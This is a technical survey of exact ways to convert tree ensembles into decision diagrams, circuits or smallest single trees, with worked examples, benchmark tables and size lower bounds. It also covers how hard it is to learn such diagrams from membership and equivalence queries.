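The program can sometimes stop a path before half the trees have voted, by looking ahead. Suppose a forest has five trees, and three of them vote for class B whenever x is at least 5, 3 and 2 respectively. Once the path through the first tree shows that x is at least 5, the second and third are also certain to vote for B. Class B then has three of the five votes, so the program doesn't need to process the remaining two trees.

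Looking ahead everywhere made the method slower, because the program has to go through every remaining tree at every leaf. Murtovi and colleagues therefore look ahead only in the first half of the trees, and only if the leading class has at least 70% of the votes so far. The full version also picks the next tree to process separately on each path, choosing the one with the fewest leaves still reachable.

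On the 19 benchmark forests, the full version was 13.6 times faster than vote adding by geometric mean, even though the vote-adding program also stopped early. For the ecoli forest, the time fell from 55 minutes to 20 seconds. The graphs were about three times larger on average. Without choosing the next tree, the method was still 12.5 times faster, and the graphs were only 1.6 times larger. That last refinement therefore adds a little speed but makes the graphs much larger.

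The ring forest shows how large the graph can become without a fixed variable order. The full version took 57 minutes, 22 times as long as vote adding, and produced 107 million nodes, 561 times the 190,706 from vote adding. Murtovi and colleagues attribute this to the ADD's variable order, which lets many more parts coincide. Choosing which tree to process next makes the graph larger still, because paths that process the trees in different orders have less in common. The paper's averages imply that without this choice, the ring graph was only about 25 times larger than the ADD.

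Murtovi's thesis adds a simplification step that avoids the size penalty of unrolling. It reports graphs 2.63% smaller on average than those from the optimised vote-adding method, at 20.49 times the speed. The thesis also compiles gradient boosted trees, in which each tree contributes a score instead of a vote. For these, the program adds scores along each path, and it ran about 52 times faster than an earlier method based on ADDs.

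### Searching for the smallest tree

Both compilers build a diagram without searching for the smallest one. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) had earlier addressed the problem of finding the smallest single tree that gives the same class as the ensemble on every input. The name comes from a 1996 report by Breiman and Shang, who trained a new tree on data labelled by an ensemble, so their tree only approximated the ensemble.

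The method divides the input space into the cells that the thresholds create. A region is a box of neighbouring cells. If every cell in a region *R* has the same class, a single leaf is enough and the required depth Φ(*R*) is 0. Otherwise the tree must split the region at some threshold *t* of some feature *j*, and the best choice is the one whose deeper half is as shallow as possible:

$$\Phi(R) = \min_{j,\,t}\left(1 + \max\{\Phi(R_{x_j<t}),\ \Phi(R_{x_j\ge t})\}\right).$$

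This is dynamic programming, in which the program solves each region once, stores the answer and reuses it whenever the region comes up again. The three-tree forest has 6 cells and 18 regions. Splitting first at x = 3 leaves one half that needs two more tests, for a depth of 3, and splitting first at x = 5 is no better. Splitting first at y = 3 leaves two halves that each need one test on x, so the smallest tree has depth 2. It first tests whether y is below 3. If so, it gives class 1 when x is below 3; otherwise, it gives class 1 when x is below 5. This is arguably the clearest statement of the forest's rule so far, and neither compiler put the test on y at the root.

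The number of regions grows much faster than the number of cells. The merged iris forests in Nakamura's experiment have up to about 20,000 cells but 35 million regions. Vidal and colleagues avoid most of them by using the fact that a region never needs a shallower tree than any smaller region inside it. If the left side of a split is at least as deep as the right, moving the threshold to the right cannot improve the result, so the program can find the best threshold by binary search. This applies when minimising depth, and minimising the number of leaves takes longer.

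The tests used forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each, on six data sets whose continuous features had been rounded to ten levels. The figures are averages over ten forests per data set.

| Data set | Leaves in forest | Leaves in smallest tree | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar candidates (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 0.01 seconds |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 0.1 seconds |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 0.2 seconds |
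| Diabetes (Pima) | 53.7 | 169.7 | 18 seconds |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 6 seconds |
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23 minutes |

A large compiled diagram might have been smaller with a better program or variable order. The trees in the last row, however, have the fewest leaves possible for reproducing these breast cancer forests, each of which has only ten small trees. A diagram could still be smaller than these trees because it can share branches.

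The running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so for larger problems Vidal and colleagues give up the guarantee of smallest size but keep exactness. Their faster program samples 1,000 cells in a region and splits where the classes separate best. If all the sampled cells have the same class, an integer programming solver checks the rest of the region. The region becomes a leaf if the solver proves that every cell has that class, and is split again if it finds an exception. This took 1.1 seconds for the breast cancer forests and gave trees with about 48% more leaves than the minimum. A separate pruning step makes the trees much smaller but no longer exact.

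### Circuits from sorting networks

Ji and Darwiche start with circuits, which stay small for every forest. Their circuits are graphs of AND and OR gates whose inputs are conditions on the features. Each class has its own circuit, which is true for exactly the inputs in that class.

A sorting network, which is a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts a list in order, counts the votes. Each comparator takes two values and outputs the larger and the smaller. When the values are true or false, the larger is their OR and the smaller is their AND. The network takes one formula per tree, which is true when that tree votes for class 1, and moves the true values to the front. Its *k*-th output is therefore true exactly when at least *k* trees vote for class 1.

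For the three-tree forest the inputs are "a holds", "b fails" and "c holds", plus a constant "false" because the network needs a power of two. The output at position two is

$$\bigl((a \lor \lnot b) \land c\bigr) \lor (a \land \lnot b),$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". It is true when at least two of the three trees vote for class 1.

With more than two classes, whether a class wins depends on how the other votes are split. A class with four votes out of ten wins if the other classes have three each, but loses if one of them has five. Ji and Darwiche therefore compare the classes in pairs. To compare A with B in a forest of *n* trees, they feed in *n* formulas for "this tree votes for A" and *n* for "this tree does not vote for B". Output *n* is true exactly when A has at least as many votes as B. The AND of these outputs over all of A's rivals gives the circuit for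 A.

The circuits grow roughly in proportion to the number of trees, apart from a factor of log² *n*. Each benchmark forest took at most 7.11 seconds. Even with 1,000 trees, the largest set of circuits had 3.8 million nodes and took 324 seconds to build. The appendicitis circuits have 1,792 nodes for both classes together, compared with 1.1 million in the ADD. For iris, the circuits are larger than the ADD, with 25,125 nodes compared with 1,802. These comparisons are approximate, because Ji and Darwiche trained new forests and copied the ADD sizes from the 2025 paper. Their ADD figure for waveform-21, 33,892,041, is ten times the original, apparently by mistake.

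The circuits can be this small because building them doesn't solve the hard part of the problem. A program can quickly write down a small circuit for the 399-tree forest that encodes the admissions checklist, but checking whether that circuit is true for every applicant is still the satisfiability problem. A program can follow the paths of a decision diagram, each of which ends in one class, whereas a circuit gives a class only for a chosen input.

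Ji and Darwiche run the same sorting network on decision graphs instead of gates to get a form that supports their explanations. At each comparator, the program computes the OR and the AND of two graphs by walking down both together, much as when adding votes. Each node tests which interval a feature lies in, and the program tracks which intervals are still possible so that no path contradicts itself. The figures below are averages per class, and both forms were built from the same forest.

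| Data set | Trees | Circuit nodes | Nodes after conversion | Time for converted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 100 | 2,355 | 39 | 1.1 seconds |
| Iris | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 3.9 seconds |
| Banknote | 100 | 3,080 | 1,783 | 14 seconds |
| Appendicitis | 100 | 2,298 | 310,011 | 34 minutes |
| Ionosphere | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 7.6 minutes |
| Wine recognition | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 53 minutes |

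The conversion shrinks the circuits for simple rules and makes the others up to about 2,000 times larger. The data sets whose circuits grow also tend to have large ADDs, and the one for wine recognition has more than nine million nodes. The three-node ADD for threeOf9 does not mean that every forest trained on that data converts to such a small diagram, since a newly trained one needed 39 nodes per class.

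### Shrinking the ensemble without merging it

An exact simplification can also keep the model as a tree ensemble. Emine and colleagues (2025) reweight the existing trees in a boosted ensemble so that many weights become zero and those trees can be removed. According to McTavish and colleagues, this "functionally identical" pruning preserves the predicted class for every possible input but not the predicted probabilities.

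McTavish and colleagues preserve both. Their method replaces each tree with its smallest equivalent. It also keeps only one tree from each group of equivalent trees and gives it the group's combined weight. Comparing every pair would be slow, so the program keeps a short list of inputs on which each retained tree gives a different pattern of answers. A new tree can only be equivalent to the retained tree that matches it on the whole list. The program compares those two in full and, if they differ, adds an input that separates them to the list.

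To find the smallest equivalent of a tree, the program makes a table with one row per leaf. Each row marks each of the tree's conditions "yes", "no" or "unknown", depending on what the path to that leaf determines. A solver searches for the smallest tree that classifies every row correctly, sending a row down both branches when the condition tested there is unknown. A tree with no errors on this table agrees with the original on all inputs. The problem is NP-hard in general, but trees of depth three are small enough for the solver to handle.

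For ensembles of 100 such trees trained with AdaBoost, the whole procedure took less than a second. How much the ensemble shrank depended heavily on the data. On COMPAS, only a quarter of the trees were distinct, and the simplified ensemble kept 20% of the leaves. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, all the trees were distinct and 97% of the leaves remained. The method also works for random forests whose trees cast votes, but not for those from scikit-learn.

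Such a simplification could come before compilation, so that a compiler that adds or unrolls trees one at a time would have fewer and smaller trees to process.

### Compiling compared with learning

A compiler needs access to every threshold and leaf. A learner could in principle work without them, but Nakamura's procedure takes its variables from the trees, and a solver used as the oracle needs the trees too.

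The learner needs less memory than direct construction because each of its nodes belongs to the final diagram. It never has to store anything like a vote diagram 141 times the size of the result. If it runs out of time, its unfinished diagram still classifies every input, though not always correctly. If direct construction stops after 60 of 100 trees, its vote diagram gives little information about the complete forest.

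The learner is at a disadvantage because it needs so many queries. For a target with 1,118,961 nodes, the size of the appendicitis ADD, Nakamura's bound is about five trillion membership queries. On random diagrams the learner used roughly a tenth of the bound, but at that rate a target of this size would still require hundreds of billions of runs of the forest, along with up to a million equivalence queries. The vote-adding compiler built the appendicitis ADD in 7.4 minutes. For a target with three nodes and nine conditions, the learner would need at most 60 membership queries and three equivalence queries, but the compiler took only 0.12 seconds. The learner would be most useful for a forest whose final diagram is small but whose intermediate diagrams are too large to build.

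The compilation experiments described here do not test that case. Murtovi and colleagues compare unrolling only with vote adding, and Ji and Darwiche compare their circuits with the published results of those two methods. Neither paper runs a query learner on its forests. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that direct construction was far faster than a learner with a solver on a small neural network. A forest has a different structure, so the gap may not hold for forests, but a learner would have to do much better than it did on the network to match direct construction.

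## How large an exact diagram must be

A learner and a compiler that use the same variable order and are exact on every assignment must produce the same reduced diagram. If that diagram has a billion nodes, neither method can produce a smaller one with that order. A counting argument gives the diagram's size and helps explain why some forests have small diagrams and others have enormous ones.

### Counting the remaining functions

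After a path has fixed the first few variables, the class depends only on the others. The remaining function is the rule that determines the class from those other variables. In the three-tree forest with the order a, b, c, the remaining function after a is "class 1 if b fails and c holds" when a fails, and "class 1 if b fails or c holds" when a holds.

Two prefixes that leave different functions cannot lead to the same node, because some ending gives them different classes. An ordered diagram therefore needs a separate node for each distinct remaining function.

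The reduced diagram needs no other nodes. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) describes a version of the diagram in which no path skips a variable and each node corresponds to one function left after fixing the variables above it. Deleting the redundant tests leaves one node for each remaining function that depends on the next variable. For the three-tree forest, the diagram has one node for a and two for b. The four assignments to a and b leave "class 1 if c holds" twice, "always class 0" once and "always class 1" once. Only the first of these functions depends on c, so c has one node. The two sinks bring the total to six.

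This count doesn't depend on the number of trees or the method of construction. It does assume a fixed order and exactness on every assignment. A diagram that is allowed to give any class to impossible assignments can be smaller, like the five-node diagram for the three-tree forest.

### The cost of a bad order

Consider a rule with 2*k* independent conditions in *k* pairs:

$$(x_1 \land y_1) \lor (x_2 \land y_2) \lor \dots \lor (x_k \land y_k).$$

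An input belongs to class 1 if both conditions hold in at least one of *k* pairs. For *k* = 20, a forest of 39 trees can represent this rule, using 20 trees with two tests each and 19 with no tests.

If the order keeps the two conditions in each pair together, as in x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, the diagram needs only 2*k* + 2 = 42 nodes, two for each pair plus the two sinks. It stays small because after each pair, either the class is already certain or no pair so far has been complete, and in the second case it doesn't matter which conditions held.

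If all the x conditions come first, the diagram must distinguish every combination of answers to them. Two combinations that differ on x₃, for example, lead to different classes when y₃ is the only y condition that holds. Each of the 2^20 combinations therefore leaves a different function of the y conditions. The tests of x form a complete tree with 2^*k* − 1 nodes, the tests of y add another 2^*k* − 1, and the two sinks bring the total to 2^(*k*+1), which is 2,097,152 for *k* = 20.

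Nakamura's ordering heuristic does not distinguish between these two orders. If each small tree tests x above y, the heuristic draws an arrow from each x to its partner y, and every arrow points forward in both orders. The choice then depends on how the program breaks ties. Nakamura's upper bound on the learner's membership queries is 7,560 with the good order and about 17.6 trillion with the bad one, which is more than the number of rows in the truth table.

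Forty variables have about 8 × 10^47 possible orders, too many to try. *Improving the variable ordering of OBDDs is NP-complete* (Bollig and Wegener, 1996) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether another order would reduce a given diagram to at most *s* nodes. Finding a good order is therefore hard even after a first diagram has been built. *The Nonapproximability of OBDD Minimization* (Sieling, 1998) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an order whose diagram is within a constant factor of the smallest, whatever the constant.

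Bollig and Wegener describe how programs in practice start from a heuristic order and improve it by local search or simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse order to avoid getting stuck. Bryant considers heuristic orders "generally satisfactory" and reports that many tasks have diagrams of reasonable size. That experience comes largely from circuits and verification, so it is only indirect evidence about forests.

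### Rules that are large in every order

Some functions need an exponentially large ordered diagram under every variable order. Bryant proved in 1991 that the middle bit of the product of two binary numbers is one of them. Representing all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier took 40,563,945 nodes, and the number grew by a factor of 2.86 with each additional bit.

Small forests can have the same problem. In *On Compiling Structured CNFs to OBDDs*, Bova and Slivovsky (2014) study rules made of overlapping pairs of conditions, where each condition can have up to three partners. An input belongs to class 1 if both conditions in any pair hold. With *n* conditions there are at most 1.5*n* pairs, so a forest of fewer than 3*n* trees can express the rule, with at most two tests per tree. Their theorem is about ANDs of ORs, but swapping the two answers to each test and the two classes gives the same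 result for ORs of ANDs, with diagrams of the same size.

The difficulty comes from how the pairs connect. The conditions and pairs form a graph, with a point for each condition and a line for each pair. Suppose this graph is an expander, meaning that it is sparse and every group of *s* points, up to half the total, has at least *cs* neighbours outside the group, for some constant *c* above zero.

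If we cut any order of the conditions in the middle, many pairs have one partner in each half, because the graph is an expander. From these we can choose pairs (a₁, u₁), …, (aₑ, uₑ), with every a in the first half and every u in the second, so that no a is a partner of another a or of the u in another chosen pair. Each condition has at most three partners, so each choice rules out only a few other pairs, and the number *e* of chosen pairs can grow in proportion to *n*.

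If the a conditions in the first half can take any combination of answers and every other condition there is answered "no", there are 2^*e* possible prefixes, none of which completes a pair. Any two of these prefixes differ on some a, say a₁. If both continue with u₁ true and every other condition in the second half false, the prefix in which a₁ holds has a complete pair and gets class 1, while the other gets class 0. All 2^*e* prefixes therefore leave different functions of the remaining conditions, so the diagram has at least 2^*e* nodes. The order was arbitrary, so this bound holds for every order.

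The proof guarantees an *e* of at least *cn*/24, which is a weak bound for small forests. If *c* were 0.1, the guaranteed minimum would be about a million nodes for 4,800 conditions and a trillion for 9,600. The true sizes may be much larger. Forests with thousands of conditions are common, as the waveform data showed, but nothing suggests that trained forests contain expanders like these.

Amarilli, Capelli and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters*, relate the width of an ordered diagram, the largest number of nodes on one level, to the pathwidth *p* of the graph of conditions, which measures how far the graph is from a simple line. Their result applies to ORs of conjunctions without negations, provided that each conjunction is short and each condition occurs only a few times. The smallest ordered diagram for such a rule has width 2^Θ(*p*),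 so its width grows exponentially with *p*. This covers both earlier examples, since separate pairs have pathwidth 1 however many there are, while the pathwidth of an expander grows in proportion to its number of points.

Voting alone doesn't cause the explosion in size. If *n* is odd and each of *n* trees tests a single condition that no other tree tests, each path only has to track the vote count so far, so the diagram has (*n* + 1)²/4 tests. That is four for the three-tree forest and 2,601 for a forest of 101 such trees.

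Unequal votes, as in boosted ensembles, can require a larger diagram. *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) lists known bounds for weighted votes on *n* conditions. For integer weights, the size is at most of order *nW*, where *W* measures how large the weights are. For arbitrary weights, the bound is of order 2^(*n*/2), because different sets of "yes" answers may have different totals that the diagram has to distinguish.

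### Forests, trees and diagrams compared

The expander rule has a small forest and a huge ordered diagram, but the reverse can also happen. In *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, de Colnet and Marquis (2023) determine which kinds of classifier a program can convert into which others with at most polynomial growth in size. Ordered diagrams are not among the eleven representations they compare, but they appear in the proofs through the parity rule, which gives class 1 when an odd number of conditions hold.

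For parity, an ordered diagram only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even. It needs 2*n* + 1 nodes: one test of the first condition, two of each later one, and two sinks. In a forest, each leaf of a tree stands for a conjunction of the answers on its path, so the ensemble compares a weighted sum of conjunctions with a threshold. De Colnet and Marquis use a 1997 theorem by Mikael Goldmann, which shows that computing parity this way takes at least ¼(4/3)^(*n*/2) conjunctions once *n* is large enough. At *n* = 200 the formula gives about 780 billion, while the diagram has 401 nodes. The bound also applies to boosted trees, whatever their weights.

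De Colnet and Marquis also show that boosted trees can be exponentially smaller than random forests. If the weights are small integers, a random forest can replace a tree of weight 5 with five copies of it. But a tree of weight 2^*n* would need 2^*n* copies, and for one of their rules no other random forest is much smaller.

A forest can in turn be exponentially smaller than a single tree. The simplest example is the majority rule, which a forest can represent with only *n* trees of one test each. The table compares the four rules, using the best variable order for each diagram.

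| Rule | Single tree | Random forest | Ordered diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of *n* conditions (*n* odd) | exponential | *n* one-test trees | (*n* + 1)²/4 + 2 nodes |
| Parity of *n* conditions | exponential | exponential | 2*n* + 1 nodes |
| *k* separate pairs | exponential | 2*k* − 1 tiny trees | 2*k* + 2 nodes |
| Overlapping pairs on an expander, *n* conditions | exponential | fewer than 3*n* tiny trees | exponential |

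The last row matters more for conversion than the parity row, because conversion starts from a forest that is already small. Parity shows only that some diagrams cannot be translated back into a compact forest.

Kumano and Akutsu (2022), in *Comparison of the Representational Power of Random Forests, Binary Decision Diagrams*, measure what happens to the majority rule between one tree and *n* trees. They prove that a forest of *T* trees, where *T* is odd and less than *n*, needs on the order of

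$$\left(\frac{2^n}{\sqrt{n}}\right)^{2/(T+1)}$$

nodes to represent the majority of *n* conditions.

The proof uses boundary inputs, where changing one condition can reverse the majority. Suppose two different inputs both belong to class 1 by a majority of one, and they share leaves for class 1 in more than half of the *T* trees. Some condition holds for the first input and fails for the second, so the paths to the shared leaves cannot test it. Changing that condition in the first input leaves those trees' votes unchanged, so the forest still gives class 1. But the input no longer has a majority, so the forest is wrong. Each boundary input must therefore have its own combination of (*T* + 1)/2 leaves. There are at least 2^*n*/√*n* boundary inputs, and the forest needs enough leaves to give each one a different combination.

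By this argument, representing 101 conditions takes at least 2.5 × 10^29 leaves in a single tree, 5 × 10^14 in three trees and about 760,000 in nine. The ordered diagram has 2,603 nodes. A single tree like the one Vidal and colleagues search for can be impractically large even when the ordered diagram is small, because a tree cannot merge the many paths that have the same vote count.

### What looser forms can save

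A fixed variable order can make the diagram large even when converting a single tree. One example has 256 data bits in 32 blocks of eight, plus five address bits. The address selects a block, the eight bits in that block encode a number from 0 to 255, and the class is the data bit with that number. A tree can test the five address bits, then the eight bits of the selected block, then the data bit they identify, so it has at most 32 × 256 × 2 = 16,384 leaves.

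An ordered diagram for the same rule needs more than two billion nodes, whatever the order. The first 31 data bits it reads belong to at most 31 blocks, so at least one block is still unread. When the address selects that block, the block can point to any of the 31 bits. If two settings of those bits differ on one bit, the block can point to that bit and give them different classes. All 2^31 settings therefore need different nodes. The tree avoids this because it reads a different block first on each branch.

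A free diagram tests each condition at most once on any path, but different paths can use different orders, and branches can still merge. Bollig and Buttkus (2018) give the hidden weighted bit as an example in *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams*. This rule counts how many of *n* numbered conditions hold and returns the answer to the condition with that number. A free diagram needs on the order of *n*² nodes for it, while an ordered one needs at least on the order of 2^(*n*/5).

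Free diagrams lack a unique reduced form. If a path may also test the same condition twice, it can require that condition to be both true and false. Bollig and Buttkus note that it then becomes NP-hard to decide whether a diagram ever gives class 1 or whether two diagrams are equivalent.

Sentential decision diagrams (SDDs) relax the order differently. A node can split the cases by a whole group of variables, rather than just one, and attach a function of another group to each case. A fixed tree divides the variables into groups, and ordered diagrams are the special case in which the first group always contains a single variable. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (Bova, 2016) shows that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than ordered diagrams. Bollig and Buttkus prove that SDDs and free diagrams can each be exponentially smaller than the other.

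A program can compare two ordered diagrams in polynomial time even if their variable orders differ. But according to *Restructuring Tree Decision Diagrams* (Berkholz and Micun, 2026), there is no known polynomial-time method for comparing two SDDs that group their variables differently.

Berkholz and Micun study a more restricted form, the tree decision diagram, which also groups variables by a tree but has a unique smallest form for each grouping. They prove that a program can compare two of these diagrams in polynomial time even when the groupings differ. They also prove that the form saves relatively little space. A tree decision diagram on *n* variables with at most *w* nodes per group has an equivalent ordered diagram of size at most on the order of

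$$(\sqrt{n}\cdot w)^{\log n + 2}.$$

This growth is quasipolynomial, which is faster than any fixed power of *n* but much slower than exponential. At *n* = 1,000, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is about 10^30, whereas 2^*n* is about 10^301. A reduction of that size could still make a diagram fit in memory, but it cannot turn exponential growth into polynomial growth.

Free diagrams and SDDs remain exponential in size for the expander rule, because the lower bounds that Amarilli and colleagues prove cover them too. General circuits such as Ji and Darwiche's stay polynomial in size for every forest, but they lose the checks that made a diagram attractive.

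### When an exact diagram stays small

A forest with few trees has a manageable exact diagram if the order of features may vary between paths. For example, unrolling five trees of eight leaves each gives at most 8^5 = 32,768 leaves, however many features the data have. With a fixed order, the bound is the product of the sizes of the trees' ordered diagrams, which can be far larger. The tree that follows addresses has 16,384 leaves, but its ordered diagram has over two billion nodes.

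The same division appears in work on explaining a forest's decisions. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* shows that several such problems are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of trees together with the number of leaves each tree has for its rarer class, so the exponential part of the running time depends only on those two numbers and the rest is a fixed power of the forest's size. Limiting only the number of trees is probably not enough. The known methods then take polynomial time for any given number of trees, but the exponent rises with each added tree.

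A diagram is also small if the forest has few distinct conditions, whatever the variable order or number of trees. The level for the *i*-th variable can have at most 2^(*i*−1) nodes, one per prefix. Near the bottom a tighter limit applies, because few different functions of the last variables exist. With two classes, for instance, only two functions of a single yes/no variable depend on it, so the last level never needs more than two nodes. For nine conditions, as in the threeOf9 forest, the diagram has at most 143 nodes. For 20 conditions, the maximum is 131,071. Each further condition roughly doubles the maximum at first, so the bound is useless for a forest with hundreds of conditions.

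For larger forests, the diagram is small only if the rule is simple in a suitable order. Bova and Slivovsky identify one such case, in which the rule is an OR of conjunctions and some order of the conditions makes each conjunction a block of consecutive conditions. If the conjunctions mention conditions *s* times in total, the diagram has at most 2*n*(*s* + 1) nodes, and a program can find the order in linear time. The separate pairs are an example, and the program would find an order that keeps partners together.

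Rules whose graph of conditions resembles a tree instead of a line also have diagrams of polynomial size, but the exponent depends on how close the resemblance is. This is usually measured by treewidth, which is 1 for a tree and higher for graphs less like one. *On OBDDs for CNFs of bounded treewidth* (Razgon, 2013) proves that for each limit *p* on the treewidth, some rules with *m* variables need diagrams of size at least on the order of *m*^(*p*/4). For a limit of 20, this bound is *m*^5, or 10^10 for 100 variables if the constant factor is 1.

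## What queries can and cannot recover

Even when a forest has a small decision diagram, a learner may have no practical way to find it. The learner's success depends on which queries it can make, what information it starts with about the target, and what form its output must take.

### Membership queries alone

Suppose a forest has *m* independent conditions and predicts class 1 for only one combination of answers. Its diagram is a chain that tests the conditions in order, exits to class 0 at the first wrong answer, and reaches class 1 after the last right one. The diagram has *m* + 2 nodes, including the two sinks. The forest can also be small, with one tree per condition that votes for class 1 if the answer is right, and *m* − 1 trees without tests that always vote for class 0.

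A learner limited to membership queries has to find the combination by trial and error. Each wrong guess returns "class 0", which rules out only that assignment. In the worst case, the learner needs 2^*m* − 1 queries before only one candidate remains. For *m* = 40, the diagram has 42 nodes, but the search can take more than a trillion queries. Guessing at random doesn't help much, since a million different guesses have less than a one in a million chance of including the combination.

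An equivalence query solves this at once, because Nakamura's learner starts by proposing "always class 0" and the only counterexample is the missing combination. From there, it needs at most 42 equivalence queries and fewer than 12,000 membership queries in total.

The same problem arises when verifying any forest's diagram. Changing the class of a single assignment adds at most *m* tests to the diagram, because only one remaining function per level changes. A learner that has not queried that assignment cannot tell the original forest from the changed one. Membership queries therefore prove a diagram exact only if they cover every assignment, or if the learner knows something about the target that rules out such exceptions.

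### What prior knowledge saves

*Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) surveys how many queries a learner needs when it knows what kind of function the target is. The survey begins with Robert Dorfman's 1943 work on testing American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory can mix blood samples and test the mixture, which is positive if any of the men sampled is infected. If exactly one man in 1,024 is infected, ten tests can find him, because each halves the number of candidates. The single-combination forest follows an equally simple rule, but querying it eliminates candidates only one at a time.

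Limiting the depth of the target also helps. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2019), in *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries*, assume that some decision tree of depth *d* represents the target. Each leaf of such a tree fixes at most *d* answers and so covers at least 1/2^*d* of all assignments, which rules out very rare exceptions. If two such trees differ, attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first gives a tree of depth at most 2*d*. At least one of its leaves marks a disagreement, so the two trees disagree on at least 1/4^*d* of all assignments. For *d* = 5, about 4,700 random assignments are enough to expose any error with 99% probability.

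Any learner for these trees needs at least on the order of 2^*d* log *m* membership queries. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon give a randomised method that takes about

$$4^d + 2^d \log m$$

queries, apart from factors polynomial in *d*, and has a small chance of error. It first assigns the *m* conditions at random to 8 × 4^*d* groups and gives all the conditions in a group the same answer. The tree tests fewer than 2^*d* different conditions, so these probably all fall into different groups. The program learns the rule in terms of groups, then uses binary search to find the condition that matters in each relevant group. With 1,000 conditions, each search takes about ten queries.

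Their deterministic method is always correct but takes about 2^(5.83*d*) queries, plus a term that grows with log *m*. The previous deterministic method took about 2^(18*d*) log *m*. These bounds are practical only for shallow trees. The smallest trees for Vidal and colleagues' breast cancer forests had 890 leaves on average, and a tree that size has a depth of at least 10. At *d* = 10, 4^*d* is about a million, while 2^(5.83*d*) is about 3.5 × 10^17.

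Depth here means the depth of a single tree that computes the whole rule, not the depth of the trees in the forest. Each tree in the single-combination forest has at most one test, but a single tree for the forest's rule has depth *m*.

The solver-guided learner in *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees* also assumes a depth limit. It chooses each query so that either reply rules out as many candidate trees as possible. When the estimated number of candidates stops falling, a SAT solver checks whether all the remaining candidates represent the same function. If they do, the learner stops. Each row below shows results for one randomly chosen target, except the first, which is the paper's worked example.

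| Features | Depth | Candidate trees | Queries used | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 432 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,024 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.2 million | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 2,000 | 9 | 32 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 million | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 × 10^15 | 26 | 32 |

The last problem is easier than the number of candidates suggests, because many trees represent the same function. There are only 32 possible inputs, so a program could query them all. The learner needed six fewer queries than that, but took up to about 4,000 seconds to choose each one. It also scores every input it has not yet tried, so the work per query grows exponentially with the number of features. The method could be worthwhile where each query takes a lot of time or money, but running a forest takes little of either.

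### Equivalence queries alone

Equivalence queries without membership queries can also be uninformative, because the oracle chooses the counterexamples. Suppose again that the target gives class 1 for only one combination, and the learner may propose only rules of that kind. If the learner proposes the wrong combination, the oracle can return that combination as the counterexample. This rules out only that candidate, so the learner may again need about 2^*m* queries. If it could propose "always class 0", it would need only one query.

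An equivalence query is proper if its hypothesis belongs to the same class of functions as the target. Nakamura's *Query Learning of Bounded-Width OBDDs* studies learners that do not know the variable order. If the diagram has at most two nodes per level, on the order of *m*³ equivalence queries are enough, or on the order of *m* proper equivalence queries combined with *m*² membership queries. If it has up to three nodes per level, no polynomial-time learner can succeed with proper equivalence queries alone. The same is true of general decision trees.

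Limiting the size of the diagrams a learner may propose creates a separate difficulty. Takenaga and Yajima prove in *Hardness of Learning Binary Decision Diagrams* that finding the smallest ordered diagram that fits a given set of examples is NP-complete. An efficient learner that used only equivalence queries and never proposed a diagram larger than the target's could solve this problem. A program would answer each query by searching the examples for one the proposed diagram misclassifies. When it found none, that diagram would be a smallest one that fits. Nakamura's experiments also use training examples to answer equivalence queries, but the learner can query the forest on inputs outside the data as well.

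### The smallest diagram and the best order

Gavaldà and Guijarro, in *Learning ordered binary decision diagrams*, prove that, unless P = NP, a polynomial-time learner needs both kinds of query and a given variable order to guarantee the smallest diagram. Their result does not rule out a learner that has less information and returns a larger diagram or another kind of classifier.

They then consider a learner that has to find the best order itself. A polynomial-time learner of this kind could be used to approximate two NP-hard problems. One is finding the best order for a known diagram. The other, optimal linear arrangement, is placing the points of a graph in a row so that the total length of its connections is as small as possible.

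The connection with the first problem is that the learner can be used to reorder a known diagram. A program that has the diagram can itself answer the learner's membership queries by following paths through it, and can answer equivalence queries in polynomial time even if the hypothesis uses a different order. By Sieling's theorem, no polynomial-time learner can therefore always come within a constant factor of the smallest diagram over all orders unless P = NP. The obstacle here is computation, since the program has complete information about the target.

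### Why small trees are hard to find

A person who wants to read the forest's rule might prefer a small decision tree to a diagram. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, give converting an opaque model into such a tree as one reason to study the problem of learning decision trees with queries. In this problem, some tree with *s* leaves is guaranteed to represent the target, and the learner can use membership queries and random examples. It must find a tree with at most *s* leaves that is wrong on no more than a small, fixed share of the inputs.

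Koch and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even if the learner receives a complete description of the target as a larger decision tree. Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a graph that touches every edge. They turn the graph into a rule with one yes/no variable per point. The rule gives class 1 when exactly two variables are "yes" and an edge joins the corresponding points.

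In any tree for this rule, the path on which every answer is "no" leads to class 0. If that path tested neither end of some edge, an input with "yes" at those two ends and "no" everywhere else would follow the same path and wrongly get class 0. The path must therefore test at least one end of every edge, so its tests form a vertex cover. Koch and colleagues enlarge the rule so that the size of the smallest cover determines the size of the smallest tree closely enough for the proof. They also show that the difficulty remains when the tree may make some errors.

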